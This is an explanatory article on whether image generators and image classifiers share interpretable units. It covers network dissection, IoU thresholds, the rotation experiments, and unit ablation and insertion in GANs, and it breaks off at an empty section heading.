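# Shared units between generative and discriminative vision models

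## Image generators, image classifiers and what it means for them to share a unit

Recognition networks take in an image and return a description of it, such as the name of the scene. Generators start from random numbers and return an image. Both are neural networks containing thousands of small components called units, each of which outputs a number for every region of the image. Many of these numbers have no obvious meaning to a person, but some track something recognisable, such as a face, a door or the edge of an object.

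In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) looked inside a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene and generators that produce pictures of kitchens and churches. The classifier and the church generator both had units that become active on trees, although nobody had given either network the label "tree".

When a human observer gives the same name to a unit in an image generator and a unit in an image classifier, the two may be the same unit learned twice or unrelated components. The difference matters to anyone who tries to understand networks by looking at their parts. If features depend more on the visual world than on a particular training run, a researcher can hope to apply what she learns about one model to the next; otherwise, she has to start again with each one.

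### Two objectives

A discriminative network, in the textbook sense, learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given an image $x$. A generative network learns $p(x)$, how probable each image is among images like those in its training set. Many generators also take a label or text prompt and learn $p(x\mid y)$. Bayes' rule turns this into a classifier, since $p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. But $p(y\mid x)$ alone is not enough to recover a generator, because it doesn't specify which photographs of churches are common and which never occur.

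The two objectives let a network neglect different things. A classifier that separates churches from kitchens may discard the tree beside the church, the weather and the number of windows, provided the label comes out right. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, give a measured case. One of their tasks is to tell from a portrait whether a person has blond hair. Very few men in the data are blond, so a network can get most answers right by detecting gender. Once it does, the loss on most examples flattens out and little gradient remains to push it towards the hair. An ordinary classifier reached 92.4% accuracy overall but only 50.5% on the group it served worst. A diffusion model that learned $p(x\mid y)$ and then classified through Bayes' rule had nearly the same overall accuracy, 91.2%, and 69.4% on its worst group. Li and colleagues put the difference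 down to the objective, which has to account for the whole image and can't stop at the easiest cue. (The architectures differed too, which muddies the comparison somewhat.)

Unlike a classifier, a generator can't ignore trees if a third of the church photographs in its training set show them, because its output would then have the wrong distribution. But if it trains only on churches, it never has to tell a church from a kitchen.

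### How the networks learn

A convolutional classifier consists of layers of small filters. Each filter slides over the grid of values from the layer below and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The last layers turn the results into one score per label. Training compares the scores for a photograph with its correct label and adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 has 13 convolutional layers and was trained on 1.8 million labelled photographs. It labels the scene correctly 53.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for guessing.

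Self-supervised encoders are trained without labels. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) train a pair of vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process the patches jointly. The two networks, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same photograph. Each turns its crop into a probability distribution over a set of learned prototypes, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher, and training adjusts the student to reduce $-\sum p_t \log p_s$. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A second loss hides some patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's output for them. Neither loss requires the student to reproduce pixels, and the student does better by computing what two crops of the same scene have in common. Encoders of the CLIP family instead learn from captions. Training pulls the encoding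 of an image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a masked autoencoder that has to produce pixels during training. Training removes a random 75% of an image's patches, passes the rest through an encoder, and has a small decoder fill in the gaps. The loss is the mean squared error between predicted and true pixel values on the missing patches only. After training, He and colleagues discard the decoder and use the encoder on whole images for recognition. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pixio, a much larger descendant with up to 5.4 billion parameters, trained on two billion web images. Yang and colleagues argue that labels and captions leave out much of what pixels contain, such as subtle lighting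 and intricate spatial arrangement.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other, a scheme that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real photograph or a generated image and puts out the probability that it is real. The two pull one quantity in opposite directions:

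$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between improving $D$ at separating real images from generated ones and adjusting $G$, using gradients passed back through $D$, so that $D$ errs more often. With unlimited capacity, the game ends when generated images follow the data distribution exactly and $D$ returns ½ everywhere. $G$ produces samples but never computes $p(x)$ for an image. $D$ is discriminative in the strict sense because it learns the probability of the label "real" given the image. *Generative Models* (2026) describes this as converting an intractable unsupervised problem into a supervised one. Every GAN generator learns through the gradients of a recognition network, so some of its features may come from the discriminator.

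Diffusion and flow models need no opponent. Training mixes a photograph $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportion, $z_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon-x$, the direction in which the mixture moves as the noise increases. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$, normally in many small steps. A one-step model learns to cover the distance at once. Yiyang Lu, Susie Lu and colleagues (2026), in *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows*, do this with the average velocity $u$ between two times $r$ and $t$. No training example supplies the average directly, but an identity ties it to the instantaneous velocity $v$, which the examples do supply:

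$$v = u + (t-r)\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

Training fits the right-hand side to $\epsilon-x$. The trained network then turns noise into an image in a single pass, using $x=z_1-u$, with $u$ taken over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

### What "discriminative" covers

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compare this model and two other families of one-step generator with three families they call discriminative: DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and Pixio. The label is odd for Pixio, which learns no $p(y\mid x)$ and is trained to reconstruct pixels. This usage goes back to Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), who counted a masked autoencoder among their five discriminative models in *Rosetta Neurons*. Oquab and colleagues use the word more narrowly, only for methods that learn from signals between images, and put masked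 autoencoders in a separate family.

In the matching literature, then, a generator is a network that outputs images, while all the other networks take images as input. A scene classifier and a diffusion model differ in both this respect and their training objective. A masked autoencoder and a diffusion model also differ in whether they take in or output images, but both learn by restoring damaged images, and Kaiming He and colleagues describe their masked autoencoder as a form of denoising. A unit shared by a masked autoencoder and a diffusion model is therefore weaker evidence that the objective doesn't matter than one shared by a scene classifier and a diffusion model.

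### Units, activation maps and the order of cause and effect

A convolutional layer applies many filters. The output of one filter over the whole image is a channel, and each channel is one unit. For an image $x$, unit $u$ takes the value $a_u(x,p)$ at position $p$, and the grid of these values is the unit's activation map. Enlarging the map to the size of the image shows where the unit is active. The last convolutional layer of the scene classifier has 512 units with 14×14 maps, and a middle layer of the church generator has 512 units with 8×8 maps.

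In a transformer, the corresponding units are in the MLP layers, which process each patch separately. For patch $t$, the layer computes a vector $m_t=\phi(Wh_t+b)$, where $h_t$ is the network's current encoding of the patch, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each coordinate of $m_t$ is one unit, and arranging its values by patch position gives an activation map. Dravid and colleagues stretch the coarser of two maps to the size of the finer one so that they can compare units from different architectures point by point. Unit numbers are arbitrary, so although unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier locates aeroplanes, unit 150 in another layer or network need not.

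Maps from a classifier and from a generator look alike, but the causal order is reversed. In a classifier, a tree in the photograph activates the "tree unit", and the unit's activity raises the score of a label such as "ski resort". In a generator, noise activates the unit before the tree appears, so the unit may be a cause of the tree. Bau and colleagues (2020) make this point about a unit that matches lamp shades in generated kitchens, which they say cannot be detecting lamp shades because it is active before there is any image. In symbols, the early layers of a generator compute a representation $r=h(z)$ from the noise $z$, and the later layers compute the picture $x=f(r)$, while in a classifier $r$ is itself a function of $x$.

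Because a GAN generator outputs images rather than taking them as input, researchers compare it with a recognition network by sampling noise, recording the generator's activations while it produces images, and then feeding those images to the recognition network. One-step diffusion models suit this procedure well because they produce one activation map per unit and image, whereas a fifty-step sampler would produce fifty.

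### Three claims behind "the same unit"

Suppose someone says that unit A in the scene classifier and unit B in the church generator are the same tree unit. This could mean any of three things, none of which entails the others. It could mean that both units deserve the label "tree", that they respond alike, position by position, over many images, or that they do the same job, so that changing either one changes how its network handles trees.

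To support the shared label, a researcher needs images in which a person or a segmentation program has marked the trees, and a measure of how far the marked area overlaps with the area where each unit is active. This method is called dissection, and it was used to find the tree units in both networks. Two units can share a label without overlapping, though. Suppose unit A is active exactly on conifers and unit B exactly on broadleaf trees, and each kind makes up half of the tree area. Each unit then has an intersection over union of 0.5 with "tree", but the two have an intersection over union of zero with each other. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues listed units with an overlap as low as 0.04, which easily allows such cases.

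To test whether two units share a response, researchers run both networks on the same images and correlate the units' activation maps across all images and positions. Rosetta Neurons are pairs that pass this test, with each unit being the other's closest match. The method in *Rosetta Neurons* doesn't use a list of concepts, so it also picks up contours and shading, which a segmentation program has no category for. But correlation doesn't show what either network does with the signal. It can also be misleading about what the units respond to. If trees in the church pictures always come with dark green texture, two units for the texture will match just as well as two units for trees.

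Only intervention can establish that two units share a causal role. Researchers force each unit to zero or to a high value and observe the output. Correlation is not enough because, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *GAN Dissection*, a unit that correlates highly with an object may not be what produces it. The two networks need different measurements because a generator ends with an image and a classifier starts with one. Turning off B, the generator's unit, should remove trees from the pictures and leave the churches standing. Turning off A, the classifier's unit, should lower accuracy on scenes that trees help to identify, such as ski resorts. Saying that the units have "the same causal role" is therefore always something of an analogy. The role also may not belong to a single unit. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that chairs in generated conference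 rooms shrink, but rarely disappear, even when a whole set of chair units is off.

### Why the units might not have matched

Every layer of a GAN generator holds all the information about the objects in the finished picture, because the later layers compute the picture from that layer, as Bau and colleagues observe in *GAN Dissection*. But a generator that draws good trees need not have a variable that turns a tree on. It could produce trees as pure pixel patterns, through many small adjustments to colour and edge spread over all the channels. The first convolutional layer of one of the paper's generators is rather like this. It determines the whole room, yet none of its units lines up well with any object, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling.

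A network trained on pixels can restore a small missing patch by extending the lines and textures around it, without representing any object, so He and colleagues hid much of the image. They tested the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier on top of the frozen encoder. Its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as they increased the hidden share towards its best value, which made the task harder but left the loss function unchanged. Yang and colleagues later hid blocks of 4×4 patches for much the same reason.

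A scene classifier can also use shortcuts. Forests, beaches and kitchens differ in colour and texture, so it could classify many photographs correctly from statistics pooled over the whole image, without locating objects such as trees. Bau and colleagues noted in 2020 that networks with quite different sensitivities to shape and texture can all perform well. Accuracy alone therefore can't establish whether a network relies on such a shortcut. The same is true in the blond-hair task, where the shortcut is gender rather than texture.

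Two networks that both represent trees could still fail to share a unit. A network may represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition, and single units then respond to mixtures of unrelated things. According to Dravid and colleagues, these mixtures differ between trained networks, so a tree feature spread across several units in one network would have no matching single unit in another. Neither $p(y\mid x)$ nor $p(x)$ contains a term that rewards representing trees in a separate unit.

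## Labelling units by the objects they overlap with

One can measure whether a particular network has such a unit anyway. Dissection treats each unit as a crude program for outlining one kind of thing and scores its outlines against correct ones. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for recognition networks, and members of the same group later adapted it to generators.

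### From an activation map to a label

The researcher first needs a dataset of images with labelled pixels. Bau and colleagues built one, called Broden, from five existing datasets. It has 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

She runs the network on all the pictures and enlarges each unit's activation map to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest known values. She then sets a threshold $t_u$ for unit $u$ and keeps only the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds it. If $M_u(x)$ is this region in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region that carries the label $c$, the score is

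$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Both sums run over the whole collection before the division, so activity in pictures without trees lowers a tree unit's score. She repeats this for every concept and names the unit after the highest-scoring one, if its score exceeds a cut-off. Bau and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.04 in their 2017 and 2020 studies.

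Ten pictures of 100×100 pixels contain 100,000 pixels. Suppose a unit is above its threshold on 1,000 of them, trees cover 3,000, and 800 are in both regions. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 800 = 3,200 pixels, so the IoU with "tree" is 800/3,200 = 0.25. If grass covers 5,000 pixels, 100 of which are in the unit's region, the IoU with "grass" is 100/5,900, or about 0.02. The unit gets the label "tree", although it misses 2,200 of the 3,000 tree pixels.

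Dividing by the union penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits 100% of the pictures that activate the neuron, and 100% of the dog pictures activate it, so each of these measures rates a wrong label as highly as "pet". Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. They then tried 18 measures on labels deliberately made too narrow or too broad, and IoU was one of five whose scores reliably dropped. On more than a million pairs of neuron and explanation, they found that plain correlation was the most accurate measure and IoU the fourth most accurate.

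### Where to put the threshold

The threshold affects the score a lot. Bau and colleagues set it in 2017 so that each unit was active on 0.5% of all positions, and raised this to 1% in 2020. Fixing the share keeps units comparable but caps their scores. Even if every active pixel lies on the concept, a unit active on 1% of pixels can't score above 0.05 for a concept that covers 20% of them. If the concept covers more than a quarter, the unit can't reach the 0.04 cut-off. A unit active on a random 1% of pixels has an expected IoU below 0.01 with any concept that doesn't fill every picture, so 0.04 is a low cut-off but at least four times what random placement would give on average.

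In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues instead chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept:

$$t_{u,c}=\arg\max_t \frac{I(a_u>t;\,s_c)}{H(a_u>t,\,s_c)}$$

Here $s_c$ records whether a pixel belongs to concept $c$. The numerator is the mutual information, the amount one learns about $s_c$ from knowing whether the unit is above $t$. The denominator is the joint entropy, the information needed to specify both. The ratio is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. If the tree unit's threshold is lowered until the unit is active on 3,000 pixels, 2,100 of them on trees, the ratio rises from 0.15 to 0.32, so the lower threshold is better by this rule. The IoU also rises, from 0.25 to 0.54, although only the threshold has changed.

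IoUs from *GAN Dissection* therefore can't be compared with those from the 2020 study. The movable threshold also removes the limit on how high an IoU can get by chance. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a class only if its IoU was above 0.05 and it was right on more than 75% of pixels. A unit active on a random tenth of the pixels would carry almost no information about a concept that covers another random tenth, but it would pass both cut-offs, with an IoU of 0.053 and 82% of pixels right.

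### Units in the scene classifier

For their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues replaced hand-labelled pictures with a segmentation network, a program that marks where any of 1,825 concepts appear in a picture. This let them test the scene classifier, a standard network called VGG-16, on the kind of photograph it had learned from. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. More than 93 of the layer's 512 units have a label, because some concepts, such as "aeroplane" and "head", match more than one unit.

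Their main example is unit 150, the aeroplane unit, whose IoU with aeroplanes is only 0.09. To test how well it detects aeroplanes, they used it alone as a classifier on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs sorted by object. A picture counted as an aeroplane if the unit's highest value anywhere in it exceeded 23.4. This separated airliners and warplanes from all the other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. A unit with a low IoU can evidently still be fairly selective.

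No training photograph was labelled "aeroplane", but the labels did include "airfield", "hangar", "runway", "landing deck" and "airport terminal", and detecting aeroplanes would help a network recognise those scenes. Bau and colleagues saw that the scene labels might therefore have taught the network about objects indirectly. For that reason they turned to generators, which are trained without labels for individual photographs.

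### Units in the generators

The generators were Progressive GANs, which learn to make very small images first and then larger ones. Each learned from photographs of one type of place in the LSUN dataset, such as kitchens or churches. The segmentation network marks the objects in a generated image, and the researcher compares the marked objects with the generator's activation maps for that image.

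One unit in a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so a single pixel pattern can't explain the match. Another 30 units in the same layer match tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in one layer match sofas. In a church generator, Bau and colleagues match unit 365 to trees, unit 43 to domes and unit 276 to towers. A conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies.

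Unit 314 of the kitchen generator matches windows. Bau and colleagues tested it in 2020 much as they had tested the aeroplane unit, using 800 generated kitchens with a large window and 800 without. A threshold on the unit's highest value classified the images correctly 78.2% of the time. But unit 314 was inactive in some kitchens with large windows, which suggests that other units can make windows too.

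In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found that the number of object units in a bedroom generator, the variety of their labels and their average IoU all rose gradually during training. When they gave the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary, the generator had units matching over 40% more types of objects, parts and materials.

### Objects, parts and layers

The kitchen generator has the most object and part classes in layer 5, one of its 15 convolutional layers. Bau and colleagues write that this layer contains 19 object-specific units and 41 units that match parts. These figures are almost certainly counts of concepts rather than units, because the chart they describe lists concepts, and Bau and colleagues add that "oven" and "chair" each match many units. The classifier's figures also count concepts, so the two sets can be compared only if this reading is right.

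| Concepts with a matching unit | Classifier, conv5_1 | Classifier, conv5_3 (last convolutional layer) | Kitchen generator, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 | 19 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 | 41 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Object labels outnumber part labels by more than two to one at the end of the classifier, and the ratio is roughly reversed in the generator. The training data may contribute to this difference. The classifier learned from 365 types of scene and the generator from one, so the generator had fewer kinds of object to represent with the same number of units. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the difference arises because drawing an oven requires handling its parts, while recognising a kitchen only requires detecting the oven.

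Besides real parts such as legs and heads, Bau and colleagues counted the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object as parts. With 335 object classes, these halves would make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts in the vocabulary. A unit that is active on the left half of ovens therefore counts as a part unit. Both networks' units were labelled from the same vocabulary, so it can't explain the contrast by itself, but some of the generator's part units may represent an object and a position rather than a real part.

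The classifier and the generator also differ in which layers contain object units. In the classifier, units match the most object classes in the last convolutional layer and the most part classes two layers earlier. In 2017, Bau and colleagues found broadly the same progression in AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers, where colours and textures dominate near the input and objects and parts become more common near the end. In the generator, the object units are in the middle layers. In a living-room generator, layers 4 to 7 have many object and part units, and from layer 10 on the units match materials, edges and colours.

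Much of this difference disappears if one counts layers from the pixels instead of from the input. In both networks, the layers closest to the pixels have units for edges, colours and materials, and object units appear further away. The remaining difference is that object units become less common towards the generator's noise input, but not towards the classifier's last convolutional layer. However, VGG-16 has three more layers after that one. These combine information from the whole picture, so they have no activation maps, and dissection can't show whether object units become less common there too.

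### How far to trust a label

Bau and colleagues checked the dissection labels for AlexNet by showing raters the image patches that activated a unit most and asking whether a phrase described them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. The gap was wider in the first layer (37% compared with 82%), partly because Broden has few words for what those units respond to.

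Bau and colleagues asked people to describe each of 512 units in a living-room generator in a word or two. At least half the answers agreed for 201 units. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of those, and raters judged 149 of the labels accurate. This is a good result for the clear cases, but it excludes the 311 units for which fewer than half the answers agreed, where a wrong label is presumably more likely.

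People agreed on a meaning for the remaining 47 of the 201 units, but these units had no confident label. One was active on the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, for which the segmentation network has no category. A fixed vocabulary will always undercount meaningful units in this way, and the undercount is larger for networks with many units for shading or abstract shapes than for networks with many units for furniture.

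In one of the five failures, people labelled a unit "sofa" after looking at the 20 pictures that activated it most, but across 1,000 pictures the unit was mostly active on ceilings. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that this risk is general. The highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and the inputs that cause lower activations are often quite different. Dissection with a top-1% threshold covers more than the top 20 pictures, but it still ignores all activations below the threshold.

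The segmentation network learned its categories from people and is itself far from perfect, with an average IoU of 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts. Some of the mismatch between a unit and the outline it is compared with may therefore come from errors in the outline. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older bedroom generator that produced distorted pictures, the segmentation network labelled parts of the indoor scenes as sky, ground and buildings, and units received those labels. The labels disappeared once they excluded units whose top pictures were statistically too unlike real photographs. Since the same segmentation network is used to label units in the classifier and the generators, a consistent mistake could give units in both the same wrong name.

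Perhaps the most awkward problem for a claim about shared units is that many units can match the same object. If a generator has 65 sofa units and a classifier has several, the label "sofa" isn't enough to pair a unit in one with a unit in the other.

### Are single units special?

Labelling units this way assumes that a single unit is a sensible thing to label. One could instead draw a map of any weighted mixture of the units in a layer. Perhaps most mixtures would look just as meaningful, and single units would be interpretable only because everything in the layer is. This was the default view in 2017, and Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, acknowledges that neuroscientists, too, mostly favour codes spread over many neurons.

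Bau and colleagues tested the idea by rotating the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The layer has 256 units, so its output at each position is a vector $f(x)$ of 256 numbers. They drew a random rotation matrix $Q$ and dissected $Qf(x)$ instead, in which each number mixes all 256 original units. The rotation loses no information, because if $g$ is the rest of the network, computing $g(Q^{T}r)$ from the rotated vector $r$ gives exactly the same answers as before. The number of concepts with a match fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if meaning were spread over all directions alike. With partial rotations, the drop grew with the angle.

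In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of concepts fell in both. To check that a network can still learn from a rotated layer, they also froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with rotated ones.

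The classification loss can't have preferred the original units to rotated ones, so something else about training aligns concepts with individual units. Small changes to training can weaken this alignment. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, accuracy rose slightly but the number of matched concepts dropped significantly. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

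These experiments used convolutional classifiers, and their result doesn't hold for every set of coordinates in a newer network. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) examined the vector that summarises the whole image in each layer of the encoder DINOv2. For each coordinate, they took the ImageNet classes that activate it, found the smallest dictionary category containing them all, and computed what share of that category's classes activated the coordinate. None of the 61,440 coordinates scored above 75%. They also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite such a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Of 491,520 autoencoder features, 479 scored above 99%, compared with 6 among as many random directions. Some of these autoencoder features correspond to whales, warships or woodwind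 instruments. However, the raw coordinates came from DINOv2's summary vector, not from the MLP layers that researchers use to match units.

### What changes with the training task

Networks with interpretable units can differ in what those units detect. Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve self-supervised networks, nearly all with AlexNet's architecture, trained on tasks such as reassembling shuffled image pieces, filling in missing regions or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture units and relatively few object units, while a network trained on scene labels matched the most concepts. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour units, presumably because its input had no colour. The network trained to predict sound had some units for objects and parts, and recognising people and cars would help it with that task. A network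 that learned to write captions had many object units.

Bau and colleagues hypothesize that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. The generators fit this well, since a convincing picture of a kitchen needs an oven. They also show that a network can learn object units without labelled pictures. The self-supervised networks of 2017 produced much worse features for classification than the supervised ones, so they may have lacked object units because they had learned little, rather than because they had no labels.

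What an individual unit detects also depends on the training photographs and the task. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an object classifier on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their label. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units switched to horses and cows. By contrast, networks that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of matched concepts, although this doesn't establish that their individual units correspond.

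### Labels in free text

Models that handle both images and language have since removed the need for a fixed list of concepts. They can propose any phrase for a unit, such as "white bars at the top and bottom", and estimate how well the phrase fits each picture. Researchers can also test a phrase by generating new pictures from it. *COSY*, a framework for evaluating textual explanations, does this with a text-to-image generator, then compares the unit's response to the generated pictures with its response to control pictures. In their 2026 study of how matches change with model size, Dravid and colleagues use GPT-5.4 to judge whether a unit responds to one coherent feature.

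Methods with a larger vocabulary usually give up information about location. In the methods that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng survey, scores for vision models that rely on a model's judgement or on generated pictures apply to whole images, while dissection works pixel by pixel. A picture generated from the word "aeroplane" will often contain sky, so measuring overlap can separate a unit for aeroplanes from a unit for sky where a score for the whole picture can't.

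A fluent description can also be wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that the reliability of automatic explanations is often unclear, and that human ratings, the natural check, can be noisy and expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) suggests that expert raters may be necessary for descriptions that take specialist knowledge to judge.

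## Switching units off and on

Even a perfect label would describe only where a unit is active. A unit in a church generator might be active almost exactly where trees appear but feed into later layers through weights near zero, so removing it would hardly change the image. A second unit might add shading to trees that other units produce. Dissection would label both units "tree", and researchers would have to intervene to distinguish them from a unit that produces trees.

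### Measuring the effect of a set of units

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues interrupt the generator partway, at the representation $r$. The researcher picks a set of units $U$ and a set of positions $P$, overwrites the values there, and lets the later layers $f$ finish the picture. Ablation writes in zeros. Insertion writes in a high constant $k$, which for trees is each unit's average value at positions where the finished picture has a tree. If $\bar r$ stands for all the values left alone, the two altered pictures are

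$$x_a=f(0,\bar r),\qquad x_i=f(k,\bar r)$$

A segmentation network then marks the trees in both. The average causal effect of the units on concept $c$ is the area of $c$ after insertion minus its area after ablation, averaged over images and positions:

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $s_c(x)$ indicates whether $c$ is present in picture $x$ at $P$. To compare common objects with rare ones, Bau and colleagues divide the effect by the concept's average area in unaltered pictures. If trees normally cover 20% of the tested area, but 50% with the units forced on and 8% with them off, the effect is 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42, or 0.42 / 0.20 = 2.1 after the division. A unit that is active where trees appear but does not help produce them would have an effect near zero, however high its IoU.

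The single number doesn't show how much comes from insertion and how much from ablation. In this example, insertion contributes 0.30 of the 0.42 and ablation only 0.12. A set of units can therefore score well because it can produce trees, even if the generator can produce most of its trees without those units.

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so the researcher has to look for a good set. Trying them all is hopeless, since there are about $4\times10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead, each unit $u$ gets a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. Partial ablation replaces $r$ with $(1-\alpha)\odot r$ at the chosen positions, and partial insertion replaces it with $\alpha\odot k+(1-\alpha)\odot r$, where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. Gradient descent then looks for the weights that minimise

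$$-\delta_{\alpha\to c}+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second, an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small, so a unit keeps a high weight only if it contributes enough to that effect. The search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit has a weight of 1. Half of the training positions contain the object, and the other half don't but would if every unit were set to $k$. Otherwise, the search would spend most of its time on positions where the object could not appear, such as patches of sky when the object is a door. Because an L2 penalty shrinks weights but doesn't select a small set of units, Bau and colleagues then keep the 20 largest weights and set the rest to zero.

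### Removing trees and windows

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units in one layer of the church generator with the highest IoU for trees, instead of searching for a set of units. This reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 generated images. The buildings did not change, and the images looked about as realistic as before. So the tree labels identify units that help produce trees. But almost half of the tree area remained, so the other 492 units can produce trees too.

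The altered picture showed walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator had computed more of the building than it needed for the original picture. They may be right, but the later layers might instead fill the gap from the surrounding wall once the tree signal is gone, much as photo-editing software does. Ablation at one layer can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the generator represents the tree separately enough from the building that the tree can be removed while the building stays.

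Some objects are much harder to remove than others. In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues could erase most of the people, curtains or windows by ablating 20 units for each, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms, and in some types of scene, similar-looking things such as paintings replaced them. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when the training photographs rarely show the scene without it. Conference rooms always have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so the generator may never have learned to generate these rooms without them.

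Another explanation is that the generator has more units for objects it draws often, so ablating 20 units is not enough to remove the chairs. The kitchen generator has this kind of redundancy. It draws some windows while its window unit, number 314, is inactive, so ablating that unit could hardly remove them. Ablating progressively larger sets of chair units would help decide between the explanations, because if this one is right, the chairs should eventually disappear.

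### Adding doors

Insertion gives a more surprising result. Bau and colleagues took the 20 units in the church generator that best match doors and forced them to a high value at one position at a time, again over 10,000 images. On a building this often produced a door, with a size and style that suited the wall around it, although the inserted values were the same every time. It worked especially well on top of an existing window. In the sky or on a tree it almost never worked. (Some of the added door pixels come from enlarging a door that was already there.)

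So the door units alone are not enough to produce a door. Bau and colleagues followed the disturbance through the rest of the network. The change grows from layer to layer, peaks at layer 12, and affects layer 14 more near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers evidently combine the door signal with information about the surroundings, which can cancel it. Bau and colleagues left open how the layers do this.

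### Removing flaws

Some units produce visible flaws in generated images. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 512 units in one layer, and in about ten minutes they found 20 units associated with such flaws. To measure the effect of ablating these units, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real photographs by the statistics of their features in a recognition network; lower is better. The distance fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were ablated. Human raters judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation.

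The improvement in a typical image is presumably smaller, because the test measured the distance on 10,000 images in which the faulty units were highly active. Ablation also can't correct every type of flaw, according to *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021). Several units can contribute to the same flaw, and switching off more of them removes normal content as well.

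The trees, doors and chairs above all come from generators each trained on a single type of scene. In large GANs trained on many kinds of image, Dravid and colleagues report in *Rosetta Neurons* that editing units directly creates artifacts, so they instead adjust the input noise until the chosen units take the values they want. This produces cleaner pictures, but changing the noise can change every unit in the network, so the edit no longer isolates what the chosen units do. The best evidence that a few units control an object in a GAN therefore comes from the generators with the narrowest training data.

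### What a classifier loses

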